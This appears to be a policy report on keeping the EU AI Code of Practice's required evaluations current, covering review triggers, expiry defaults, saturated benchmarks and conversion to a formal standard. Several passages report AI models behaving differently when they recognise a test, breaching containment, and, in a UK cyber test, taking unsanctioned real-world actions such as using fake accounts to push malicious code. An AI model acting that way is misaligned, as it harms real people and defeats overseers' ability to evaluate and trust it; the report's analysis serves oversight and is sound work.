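> Before release, the provider shall assess how much the model would help an attacker carry out a serious cyberattack. The evaluation must be realistic, reproducible and able to detect differences between current models. The AI Office will presume that a method listed as current in the annex has these properties, unless evidence shows otherwise. A provider may use another method if it shows that the method detects dangerous abilities at least as well. No provider may rely on a method after the AI Office retires it.

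The AI Office could publish a list of current methods as guidance straight away, because signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with its guidance. The power to retire a method would have to be added in a revised Code, since it could take away an option that the signed text leaves open. Once the companies had accepted that revision, the Office could update the list without asking them to sign again.

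## Set review dates, triggers and expiry

An annex of evaluation methods stays current only if someone is required to review it. The Code requires companies to review their own safety documents often and on many grounds, but it leaves the review of its own text mostly to the AI Office's judgement.

### What the Code provides

Article 56(8) of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, calls for reviews of a code only "as appropriate" and sets no date. In its *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the European Commission promises a review at least every two years. Counted from publication, the first is due by July 2027, a few weeks before the grace period for older models ends. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary of the Commission's opinion of August 2025, refers to *updates* at least every two years, but the FAQ promises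 only reviews, which can leave the text unchanged.

Companies' own documents are on a tighter schedule.

| Document | Latest date for another look | What brings it forward | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's safety framework | 12 months | Reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate or that the company isn't following it | The company |
| The report on one of a company's most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | The company |
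| The Code's text | 2 years | New technology, changed risks or experience with the rules, if the AI Office chooses to act | The AI Office, then each signatory |

The 12-month interval for reassessing frameworks was negotiated. According to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, the first draft required reassessment every year and a later one required it every six months. The final text returned to a year but added triggers for earlier reassessment, including serious incidents and near misses involving a similar model at another company. The assessment must also consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months.

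Two further duties in the chapter, as the European Commission published it, would help anyone planning a review of the Code itself. Each company must list in its model report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold, so in effect it writes its own triggers. Each company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The AI Office receives these estimates, so it could, for example, schedule a review of the biological tests to finish before any company expects to reach its next biological tier.

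In 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models had breached containment, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments. Incidents of this kind can oblige a company to reassess its framework, but they don't yet oblige the AI Office to ask whether the evaluations required by the Code should have detected the behaviour beforehand.

The Signatory Taskforce holds the most regular discussions of the Code. It began work in January 2026 and had met four times by July. The European Commission's main page about the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, states that the taskforce's purpose is to facilitate a coherent application of the Code. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, and the signatories are its members. It is a good place to discover that a clause isn't working, but the people most likely to point out that a test is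 too easy, such as academic evaluators, aren't members.

A new text would need new signatures. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, and it hasn't explained what happens if only some of them sign the new version. A company that declines would presumably remain committed to the old text, so two versions could operate side by side. The Commission has some leverage because, as CADE notes, it can reassess whether the Code is adequate. If it found only the new version adequate, the old one would lose most of its value to the companies that had kept it.

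### What the drafting chairs asked for

The experts who led work on the safety chapter wanted the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code. They suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, so that companies could plan. Independent experts would take part, but the process could be lighter than the nine months spent drafting the Code. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately, "only in very rare and exceptional cases", and continuous guidance from the AI Office between updates.

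The Commission adopted the two-year interval and reserved the right to issue guidance. It has said that the AI Office may propose a streamlined process for updates, but the FAQ includes no equivalent of an emergency update. One obstacle is the need for signatures, which the drafters had already accepted in the preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). An update that takes effect at once can therefore bind only companies that have agreed in advance to accept it, and few would agree to accept any update without seeing it first. They might agree to a narrower power, such as letting the AI Office suspend its reliance on one named test for 90 days.

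Organisations that otherwise wanted different things supported regular updates. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the third draft mostly consolidated what companies already did, and hoped that updates would produce a stronger code over time. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, welcomed updates in its *EU AI Act* comments because they would let companies concentrate on immediate risks instead of predicting technology years ahead. Both were accepting a first version they considered imperfect in return for later ones. If no later version comes, the institute is left with a weak code, and the code never covers the risks that Hugging Face wanted to postpone.

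By early December 2026 there was no public sign that a review had begun. In September the Commission was still offering only the July 2025 text. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covered November meetings of the Act's Advisory Forum and AI Board and new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but reported no review. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's planned work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, and doesn't mention a review either. The AI Office still has until July 2027. So far it has preferred to interpret the existing wording, as in the European Commission's October report on Commitment 8.

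### How far models move between reviews

METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI models on its tasks, which are largely software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. If this pace held, the horizon would grow over *t* months by a factor of

2^(*t* / 3.6)

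| Time since the last change | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 24 months | 102 times |
| 30 months | 323 times |

The last row is the realistic one for the Code's text. If the AI Office starts a review every 24 months and needs another six months to agree a new version and collect signatures, a clause can be 30 months old before anything replaces it.

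A two-year interval looked more reasonable when the Code was new. In March 2025, METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months, which gives about 11-fold growth in two years. The same interval now covers roughly nine times as much growth.

The same arithmetic gives a rough life expectancy for a test made of long tasks. If the hardest tasks take a skilled person *L* hours and the best model's horizon is *H* hours, models will complete half of those tasks after

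*t* = 3.6 × log₂(*L* / *H*) months

With *H* at 24 hours and *L* at 96 hours, that is about 7 months. If the test's developers made the hardest tasks ten times longer, each would take an expert 960 hours, or almost half a working year. This would add only one year, for a total of 19 months, and measuring how long people need for the tasks would become very expensive. Harder versions of the same test will therefore keep it useful for a while, but the code will still need a review date.

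Little else follows from this calculation. A model that handles tasks ten times as long isn't ten times as dangerous, and progress on software is weak evidence of how quickly models improve at laboratory biology or at manipulating people. Some tests will stop being useful sooner than the formula predicts because models already answer nearly every question correctly. Others may hardly follow the trend. For example, the result of testing whether outsiders can get past a model's safeguards depends on the attackers and the safeguards as much as on the model's ability. The trend may also change, as it did between METR's two estimates. A doubling time of 3.6 months implies growth of about a million times over six years, which is a reason not to extrapolate that far.

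The arithmetic does support reviewing some clauses more often than others. A duty to record test conditions can wait for the two-yearly review. A list of acceptable cyber tests probably needs reviewing every year, and a fixed limit on how long a model may work on each task needs reviewing every six months.

### Provisional standards with and without an expiry date

Standards bodies have long published provisional documents, and two of them chose opposite defaults.

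The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issues Publicly Available Specifications when a market can't wait for a full International Standard. A specification needs less agreement than a standard, but ISO's rules limit its life to three years, which the responsible committee can extend once by up to three more. The committee must then turn it into another kind of ISO document or withdraw it.

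ISO/PAS 21448, published in January 2019, shows the process working. It covers driver-assistance systems that cause danger without malfunctioning, for instance when a camera misreads an unusual scene. ISO replaced it with a full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022. Engineers could use a common text for more than three years while the committee worked on a better one, and everyone involved knew the deadline. One success doesn't show how often committees substantially improve a text before the deadline, because they can also convert a specification into a standard with few changes.

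The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical standards of the internet, relied on reviews instead of an expiry date. Under its 1996 rules, RFC 2026, a specification entered the standards track as a Proposed Standard, which engineers were to regard as immature. It could advance through two further stages as people gained experience with it. If it stayed at one stage for 24 months, the IETF's steering group had to review it then and every 12 months afterward.

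Most specifications never left the first stage, because engineers had little to gain from promoting a specification that was already widely used. TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3, successive versions of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, both came out at that stage, as Proposed Standards. The required reviews didn't take place, and in 2011 the IETF dropped the requirement in RFC 6410, which also merged the two higher stages.

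The first review was due after two years, as it is for the Code, and nothing happened if the steering group skipped it, which is a warning for the AI Office. But RFC 6410 also records that the missing reviews had caused no visible harm. This is plausible because anyone can propose a better protocol to the IETF, and websites can support the old and new versions at once. TLS 1.3 replaced TLS 1.2 in 2018 even though TLS 1.2 had never been promoted. Skipping a review does little harm when a standard can be replaced without one. Under the Code, companies can replace their methods without a new text, but they can't shorten a closed list or move a baseline date that way, so a missed review would do the most harm where clauses set such lists and dates.

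### What happened to sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen defended such clauses in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that when legislators know little about a new problem, a temporary law lets them act now and decide again once they know more, which limits the harm from a wrong first guess. Sofia Ranchordás made a related argument, focused on innovation, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She argued that an expiry date does little unless legislators also say at the start what they want to learn and evaluate the results before the date arrives.

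Expiry dates often don't end the measures they apply to. In 2001, the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two new dates, which it later extended several times. American states had a similar experience with expiry dates for their own agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within about five years 36 states had one. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and abolished few agencies, and a number of states later suspended or repealed their laws.

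A good rule should be renewed, but outsiders can't tell from a routine renewal whether anyone checked that the rule still works. Renewing an evaluation requirement without that check would be worse than giving it no expiry date, because companies could cite the renewal as proof that the AI Office still considered the test good enough.

The opposite failure is letting a rule expire while people still need it. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security issued interim security rules for chemical plants that terrorists might attack. Congress had authorised the programme for three years and then kept extending it. The programme lapsed on 28 July 2023 because Congress didn't pass another extension in time, not because it had decided the plants were safe. The department could no longer inspect more than 3,000 high-risk plants or require them to follow their security plans.

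Frequent expiry makes this kind of accident likely. If a code expires every two years and each renewal has a 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all five renewals over a decade will be on time is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance of at least one gap. Shorter lives keep the methods more current but increase the risk of a gap.

### Choose the trigger, the petitioner and the default

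Drafters can set both a calendar date, to catch slow decline and neglect, and a trigger, to catch sudden change. The review then happens at whichever comes first, as the Code already provides for companies' frameworks. Neither guarantees a change. For example, the government completed three scheduled reviews of the DES encryption standard without replacing its weak algorithm.

Aviation has a demanding version of the event trigger. Regulators approve the software tools that manufacturers use to check aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the rules for reusing an approved tool. If nothing has changed, the approval stands. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must have it reapproved, and the extent of the reapproval depends on what the change affects. If only the surroundings have changed, the approval lapses unless the applicant shows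 that the new surroundings are equivalent to the old ones. Zietsman uses these rules as an analogy to promote a framework for documents that instruct AI agents. The analogy arguably fits evaluation methods better, because tests and checking tools both produce evidence that other people rely on.

Suppose the AI Office accepts a cyber test after checking it on models that work for two hours per task, and a year later customers routinely let models work for three days. Under the aviation rule, the acceptance would lapse without officials having to prove that the test had failed. It would resume once a company showed that scores from two-hour runs still predicted what models could do in three days.

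Someone has to notice such changes, but the drafting chairs warned in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. That may be improving. According to Uuk, the Office presented a stocktaking of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum in November 2026. The scientific panel, whose members took office in June, can alert the Office to systemic risks and is planning work on evaluations. Letting the panel start a review would take little extra effort, since it will already be reading the evidence.

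Signatories and outside researchers should also be able to request a review. To keep the number of requests manageable for a small office, the code could require evidence with each one, such as results from the listed test and a better one on the same models. The Office could decline a request, but it would have to publish an answer with reasons by a fixed date. This would take little work and let others see when a request had been neglected.

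The most important choice is what happens if the date passes and nobody has decided anything.

| Default | Effect on protection | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The clause continues | An outdated test still counts | Companies whose models pass it easily |
| The clause expires | The duty disappears | Companies that dislike the duty |
| A stricter clause takes over | Protection rises, perhaps by too much | Critics who want stricter rules |
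| The method loses its presumption, but the duty continues | Companies must justify the method themselves | Almost nobody |

The last default avoids both the IETF's problem and the one at the chemical plants. Companies still have to evaluate their models after the deadline, so there is no gap, but they can no longer cite the list and have to explain why their tests are good enough. That means more work for them and for the officials who read the explanations, so both have a reason to finish the review on time.

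With expiry dates, a sound test could lose its status because the Office was too busy to review it, and a company partway through an evaluation would be left using a test that no longer counted. A short transition period would solve most of this problem.

### A model clause

The following clause could accompany an annex of current methods:

> The AI Office will review each listed method within 12 months of listing or renewing it. It will begin a review within 30 days if the Scientific Panel requests one, or if a serious incident involves an ability that the method failed to detect. Anyone may request a review by submitting test results, and the AI Office will publish a reasoned answer within 60 days. The AI Office may renew a method only on the basis of results from models released in the previous six months. If it has not renewed a method by the review date, the presumption in favour of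 that method ends, but the provider's duty to evaluate continues. A provider that began an evaluation before the review date may rely on the presumption for a further three months. In an emergency, the AI Office may suspend the presumption immediately, for up to 90 days.

The requirement for recent results is meant to prevent routine renewal. An official can't extend a method by repeating last year's reasons, because someone has to run it on new models first. Companies run these tests before each release, so the results will usually exist already.

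Reviewing every twelve months is a compromise between keeping up with models and limiting the work. On METR's trend, models' time horizon would still grow tenfold between reviews, so the clause also needs triggers. Reviewing every six months would cut that growth to about threefold but double the work. If the annex lists 12 methods and each review takes one official four weeks, yearly reviews take 48 weeks of work, or about one full-time post. The AI Office could staff this, but staggered dates would help it avoid 12 reviews in the same month.

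If the AI Office published the annex as guidance, the Office itself would be granting the presumption, so it could set an end date for the presumption or suspend it on its own authority. This would also achieve much of what the drafting chairs wanted from emergency updates, because the Office can announce immediately that it no longer accepts a particular test without further evidence, even though it can't impose a new duty that quickly.

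## Recognise when a required evaluation no longer measures the risk

Reviewers of a listed method have to recognise when it has stopped working. An evaluation can fail by giving every new model nearly the same high score. It can also make a capable model look weak, or a badly behaved one look well behaved. These last two failures are more dangerous because nobody has a reason to check a reassuring result.

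### Scores near the ceiling

A test separates models best when they answer about half the questions correctly. Suppose one model's odds of answering a question correctly are four times another's. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 80%. If the weaker model scores 95%, the stronger one scores 98.7%. On a test of 200 questions, that 3.7-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

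The real ceiling can be well below 100%, because some questions are faulty. In 2025 developers routinely advertised their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the set, announced that it would stop reporting those scores. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found faults in at least 59.4% of them, such as checks that reject working solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved every sound problem and no others would score about 84%, and the best models were already scoring around 80%. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training, and it recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro.

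Developers have reported the same problem with tests for dangerous abilities in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so they no longer helped rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as no longer informative enough about frontier models. It turned to harder tests, including one that required the model to develop working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser.

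The Firefox test is a better replacement than the survey, because another team can repeat it and a weaker model will visibly fail it. In May 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which also used a staff survey. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report, including its own evaluations.

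Inspectors should be careful about calling a saturated test broken. Developers use many of these tests to show that a model can't yet do something, and a high score removes that reassurance. The developer should decide what the score means for the model before dropping the test. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people substantial help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, although it hadn't established that the model needed them.

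### Results that can't rule out an ability

Even before scores reach the ceiling, the uncertainty around a result can become too wide to support a decision. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a code required extra safeguards above 40 hours, the estimate would be well below the threshold, but the interval would include it. Inspectors should therefore compare the threshold with the upper end of the interval.

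In June 2026 METR ran a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement also relied on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic, so an inspector couldn't have reached it from the test results alone.

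Another warning sign is a result that changes with the method of analysis. In March, METR reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. It explained that results had become more sensitive to analysis choices as its set of tasks saturated. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people who had tried the tasks and failed, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. Every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The trend may therefore be sound even when the data are too imprecise to support a threshold of, say, 40 hours.

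Equal steps on the scale may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

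In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR had added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. Somebody has to judge the results of open-ended work, however. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

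These tasks still show a gap between models and people, which a saturated test can't do. But an official can't rerun them cheaply, and two experts may disagree about what counts as useful. Long tasks also take a lot of expert time, even when a computer can check the answers. If a new test has 40 tasks that each take an expert 40 hours, and two experts attempt each one, the developers need 3,200 hours of expert work, or about two years of full-time work, before they know how hard the test is for people.

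### Models that recognise the test

Some evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, and they work only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. The Opus 4.6 system card reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing. But the model's outputs often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

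Even experts with good access can disagree about what such results mean. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test. Either would produce the same good scores, so running the test again wouldn't show which explanation was right. Evaluators need a different kind of evidence, such as records of ordinary use or a test that more closely resembles ordinary use.

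Inspectors can ask how often a model mentioned being in a test, and whether it behaved differently in those runs. A low rate is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

METR reviewed that report's section on misalignment, the possibility that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities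 were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The conclusion that a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable holds only until its successors improve, and someone has to measure when they do. METR found in November that this measurement is getting harder, which weakens the reassurance it gave in October. METR had much greater access to the company's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). There, for example, it agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had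 already crossed their early warning threshold for automated research.

### Setups too weak for the model

Low scores can also come from an outdated setup. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models' attacks on practice networks under different token budgets, which limit how much text a model can process and produce. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which an attacker could do with more money and no special skill, improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off.

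An inspector can therefore ask for scores at several budgets. If the score stops rising well before the largest budget, more of the same resource probably won't change the result. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the result depends on where the evaluators stopped. The same check works for the number of attempts and the time allowed for each task, but it won't show how the model would have scored with better tools.

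### Incidents that the test didn't predict

The UK institute tested Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. A score that recorded only whether the model retrieved the data would not have shown these actions.

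One incident doesn't show that a behavioural test has failed, because even a good test can miss rare events. If a model behaves well in all *n* runs of a test, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its rate of bad behaviour in those conditions is below about

3 / *n*

After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3%. One incident in a million monitored uses is well below it. Fifty incidents in 5,000 uses would be 1%, more than three times the limit, so the test must have missed something or people must be using the model in ways the test doesn't cover.

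Developers may also undercount incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases of models reaching real systems during cyber tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An inspector should ask how a company looked for incidents before treating a low count as reassuring.

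Tests can also overstate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples mean little, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a separate capability index and ordinary research at a company is messier than a benchmark. But the gap is large enough that an inspector should ask whether a misuser's project would be more like a benchmark task or ordinary research.

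### The European car test

Researchers have measured how far a required car test can drift from real use. From the early 1990s, the EU measured cars' fuel consumption and emissions with the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes at an average of 34 km/h. The urban part of the cycle dated from 1970. The driver took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h, and the air conditioning stayed off.

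*From Laboratory to Road* (2016), a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the official figures with data on about a million cars from drivers, leasing companies and magazines. The average new car sold in 2001 emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test. For cars sold in 2015, the gap was 42%. The gap in fuel consumption was the same, because carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel burned.

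| Average new car | 2001 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official emissions | about 170 g/km | about 120 g/km | −29% |
| Gap on the road | 9% | 42% | |
| Implied real emissions | about 185 g/km | about 170 g/km | −8% |

The gap could grow while every car passed because the authorities checked whether a measurement followed the procedure, not whether it matched results on the road. The procedure allowed manufacturers to test with a fully charged battery and favourable tyres, and to declare a value up to 4% below the one they measured. Manufacturers could also fit technology that performed better in the test than in traffic. Stop-start systems, for example, benefited because the car stood still for almost a quarter of the test cycle.

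From 2009, EU law also set binding targets for the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, so every gram saved in the laboratory was worth money. Manufacturers could widen this gap without anything like Volkswagen's cheating software, which concerned nitrogen oxides. Driving habits don't explain the trend well either. People have always driven faster than the test cycle, which accounts for a steady gap, but their habits would have had to change enormously to add 33 percentage points in 14 years. A steady gap would also have done less harm, because buyers and officials could have allowed for it.

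In September 2017, the EU began replacing the cycle for newly approved types of car, and a year later it extended the new test to nearly all new cars. The new laboratory cycle is faster and lasts 30 minutes, and a separate test measures some pollutants on public roads. The gap shrank, then began growing again. For petrol and diesel cars in Germany, the ICCT found that it rose from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. New cars now record their fuel use, so officials can track the gap without relying on volunteers.

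AI developers have a similar incentive when a low score lets them avoid safeguards or a delay. But the ICCT could use drivers' own fuel records, whereas developers hold most records of how people use AI models. Serious misuse is also much rarer than refuelling. Officials will therefore find it harder to tell when an AI test no longer measures the risk than when a car test no longer reflects real fuel use. They should ask for usage and incident data before they suspect a problem.

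### Repeat, supplement or retire

To *repeat* an evaluation is to run it again with more tasks or a stronger setup. To *supplement* it is to keep it and add another kind of evidence. Once officials *retire* an evaluation, developers can no longer cite it to show that a model is safe, though anyone may keep running it.

| Sign | What to ask for | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models all score near the practical ceiling | Scores of the last three models, and a check of the questions they failed | Supplement with a harder test, and retire the old one once the new one works |
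| The confidence interval includes the threshold | The interval, and results under another reasonable analysis | Repeat with more tasks, and treat the threshold as crossed until the result is clear |
| The model behaves differently when it recognises the test | Behaviour in the test and in monitored use | Supplement, since repeating the same test won't help |
| The score is still rising when the budget runs out | Scores at several budgets | Repeat with a larger budget and better tools |
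| Incidents are more common than the test allows | The number of incidents and of monitored uses, and how the company searched | Supplement at once, and retire the test if evaluators can't adapt it to detect the behaviour |
| The developer relies on other evidence for its own decisions | The reasoning in its model report | Retire the test if the other evidence is better |

Suppose a model completes 61 of 100 cyber tasks, and the developer has promised extra safeguards at 70%. The 95% interval runs from about 51% to 71%, so it includes the threshold. The developer allowed two hours per task, and the model had completed only 48 tasks after one hour, so more time might raise the score further. Both are reasons to repeat the test. With eight hours per task, the model completes 78, and the developer has to add the safeguards. Retiring the test would have been a mistake, because the tasks were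 still good and only the time limit was out of date.

Retiring a test can conflict with enforcing the safeguards it triggers. A company may ask to retire a test just after its model has exceeded the threshold, and it may well be right that the test is too easy. The AI Office can agree and still require the safeguards until a harder test shows that the model doesn't need them. This gives the company a reason to build the harder test quickly.

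### Run the old and new tests together

Retiring a test ends direct comparisons with earlier models, including safe reference models, unless evaluators run the old and new tests on the same models for a while.

The overlap between the old and new tests has to begin before the old one saturates. Suppose the new test divides every model's odds of success by four. A model that scores 50% on the old test would score 20% on the new one, and a model that scores 51% would score 20.6%. Near the ceiling, the conversion is much less precise. Old scores of 98% and 99% correspond to new scores of 92.5% and 96.1%, so on a 100-question test one lucky answer shifts the prediction by more than 3 points. Evaluators could start running the new test when the best model reaches about 70% on the old one. They should include several older models while developers still keep them available.

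METR's comparison of its old and new sets of tasks in January 2026 shows why the overlap matters. From 2024 onward, models' horizons doubled every 109 days on the old set and every 89 days on the new one. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Without results on both sets, readers could have mistaken part of this difference for faster progress. A code can reduce this problem by requiring a written rule for choosing tasks.

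The EU also produced results for its old and new car tests side by side. Its emissions targets still referred to the old test, so the Commission's Joint Research Centre built a simulation that converted new test results into old ones. The EU then planned to base future targets on each manufacturer's results under the new test. In 2018 the Commission found signs that some manufacturers were declaring inflated emissions values, since a higher starting point would make later percentage cuts easier. It responded by calculating the targets from measured values instead.

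AI developers could be tempted to do something similar. If a new threshold depends on how current models score, a developer gains by making those models look strong on the new test and later ones look weak. An outside evaluator should therefore test at least some of the models used in the overlap, using the same setup for both generations.

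## Turn an interim code into a formal standard

By late October 2026 the EU had one harmonised standard under the AI Act, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write the standard for general-purpose models that would replace the Code. Drafters therefore have time to decide which of the Code's clauses belong in a standard, and they can learn from earlier codes that became standards or law.

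### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the Commission to one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A technical committee writes a draft, and anyone can comment on it during the enquiry stage. The national standards bodies then normally hold a formal vote. Once the standards body has published the text, the Commission checks it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. This citation triggers the presumption of conformity.

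The European Commission described its checks in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Its officials use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Four of the criteria would matter to anyone converting the Code:

- The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
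- The standard should avoid interpreting the law.
- Requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

Much of the Code would fit this list poorly. Phrases such as "at least state-of-the-art" and "appropriate" leave much to judgement. Other clauses concern the company. One, described in the European Commission's report on Commitment 8, requires it to give the people who manage risk enough staff, money and computing power.

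The last criterion can't be absolute, because the Commission has cited a standard that is entirely about how companies manage themselves. It presumably accepted that standard because the Act requires high-risk providers to have a quality management system. Article 55 also regulates what providers do, so drafters could ask for the same treatment. But the first two criteria would still push them to replace open wording with named methods and numbers, which go out of date soonest.

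The Commission can accept a standard with restrictions. In January 2025 it cited the EN 18031 standards on the security of radio equipment, but withheld the presumption of conformity from devices that let users go without a password. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

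### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies. When the Commission replied, it had seven officials registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. These observers advise on the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the text or vote.

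It is hard to find out whom the experts work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that it holds no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence of balance, because an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients, and a head count doesn't show who writes the drafts.

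The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work of all kinds. The annual payments range from €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, which leads the JTC 21 group that drafts the risk and quality management standards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has since asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

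A committee for general-purpose models would also have few independent experts to draw on, because only a few companies have tested frontier models before release, and most of the outside evaluators who have done so depend on those companies for access. Balancing the committee's seats among stakeholders would help less than adding independent members who have run the tests themselves.

### How the first standard arrived

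The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records two missed deadlines. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. In June 2025 it extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

The work was difficult partly because the committee couldn't simply adopt international standards. The Commission had examined ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and found that its concept of risk and its overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed all the European drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and the way they fitted together.

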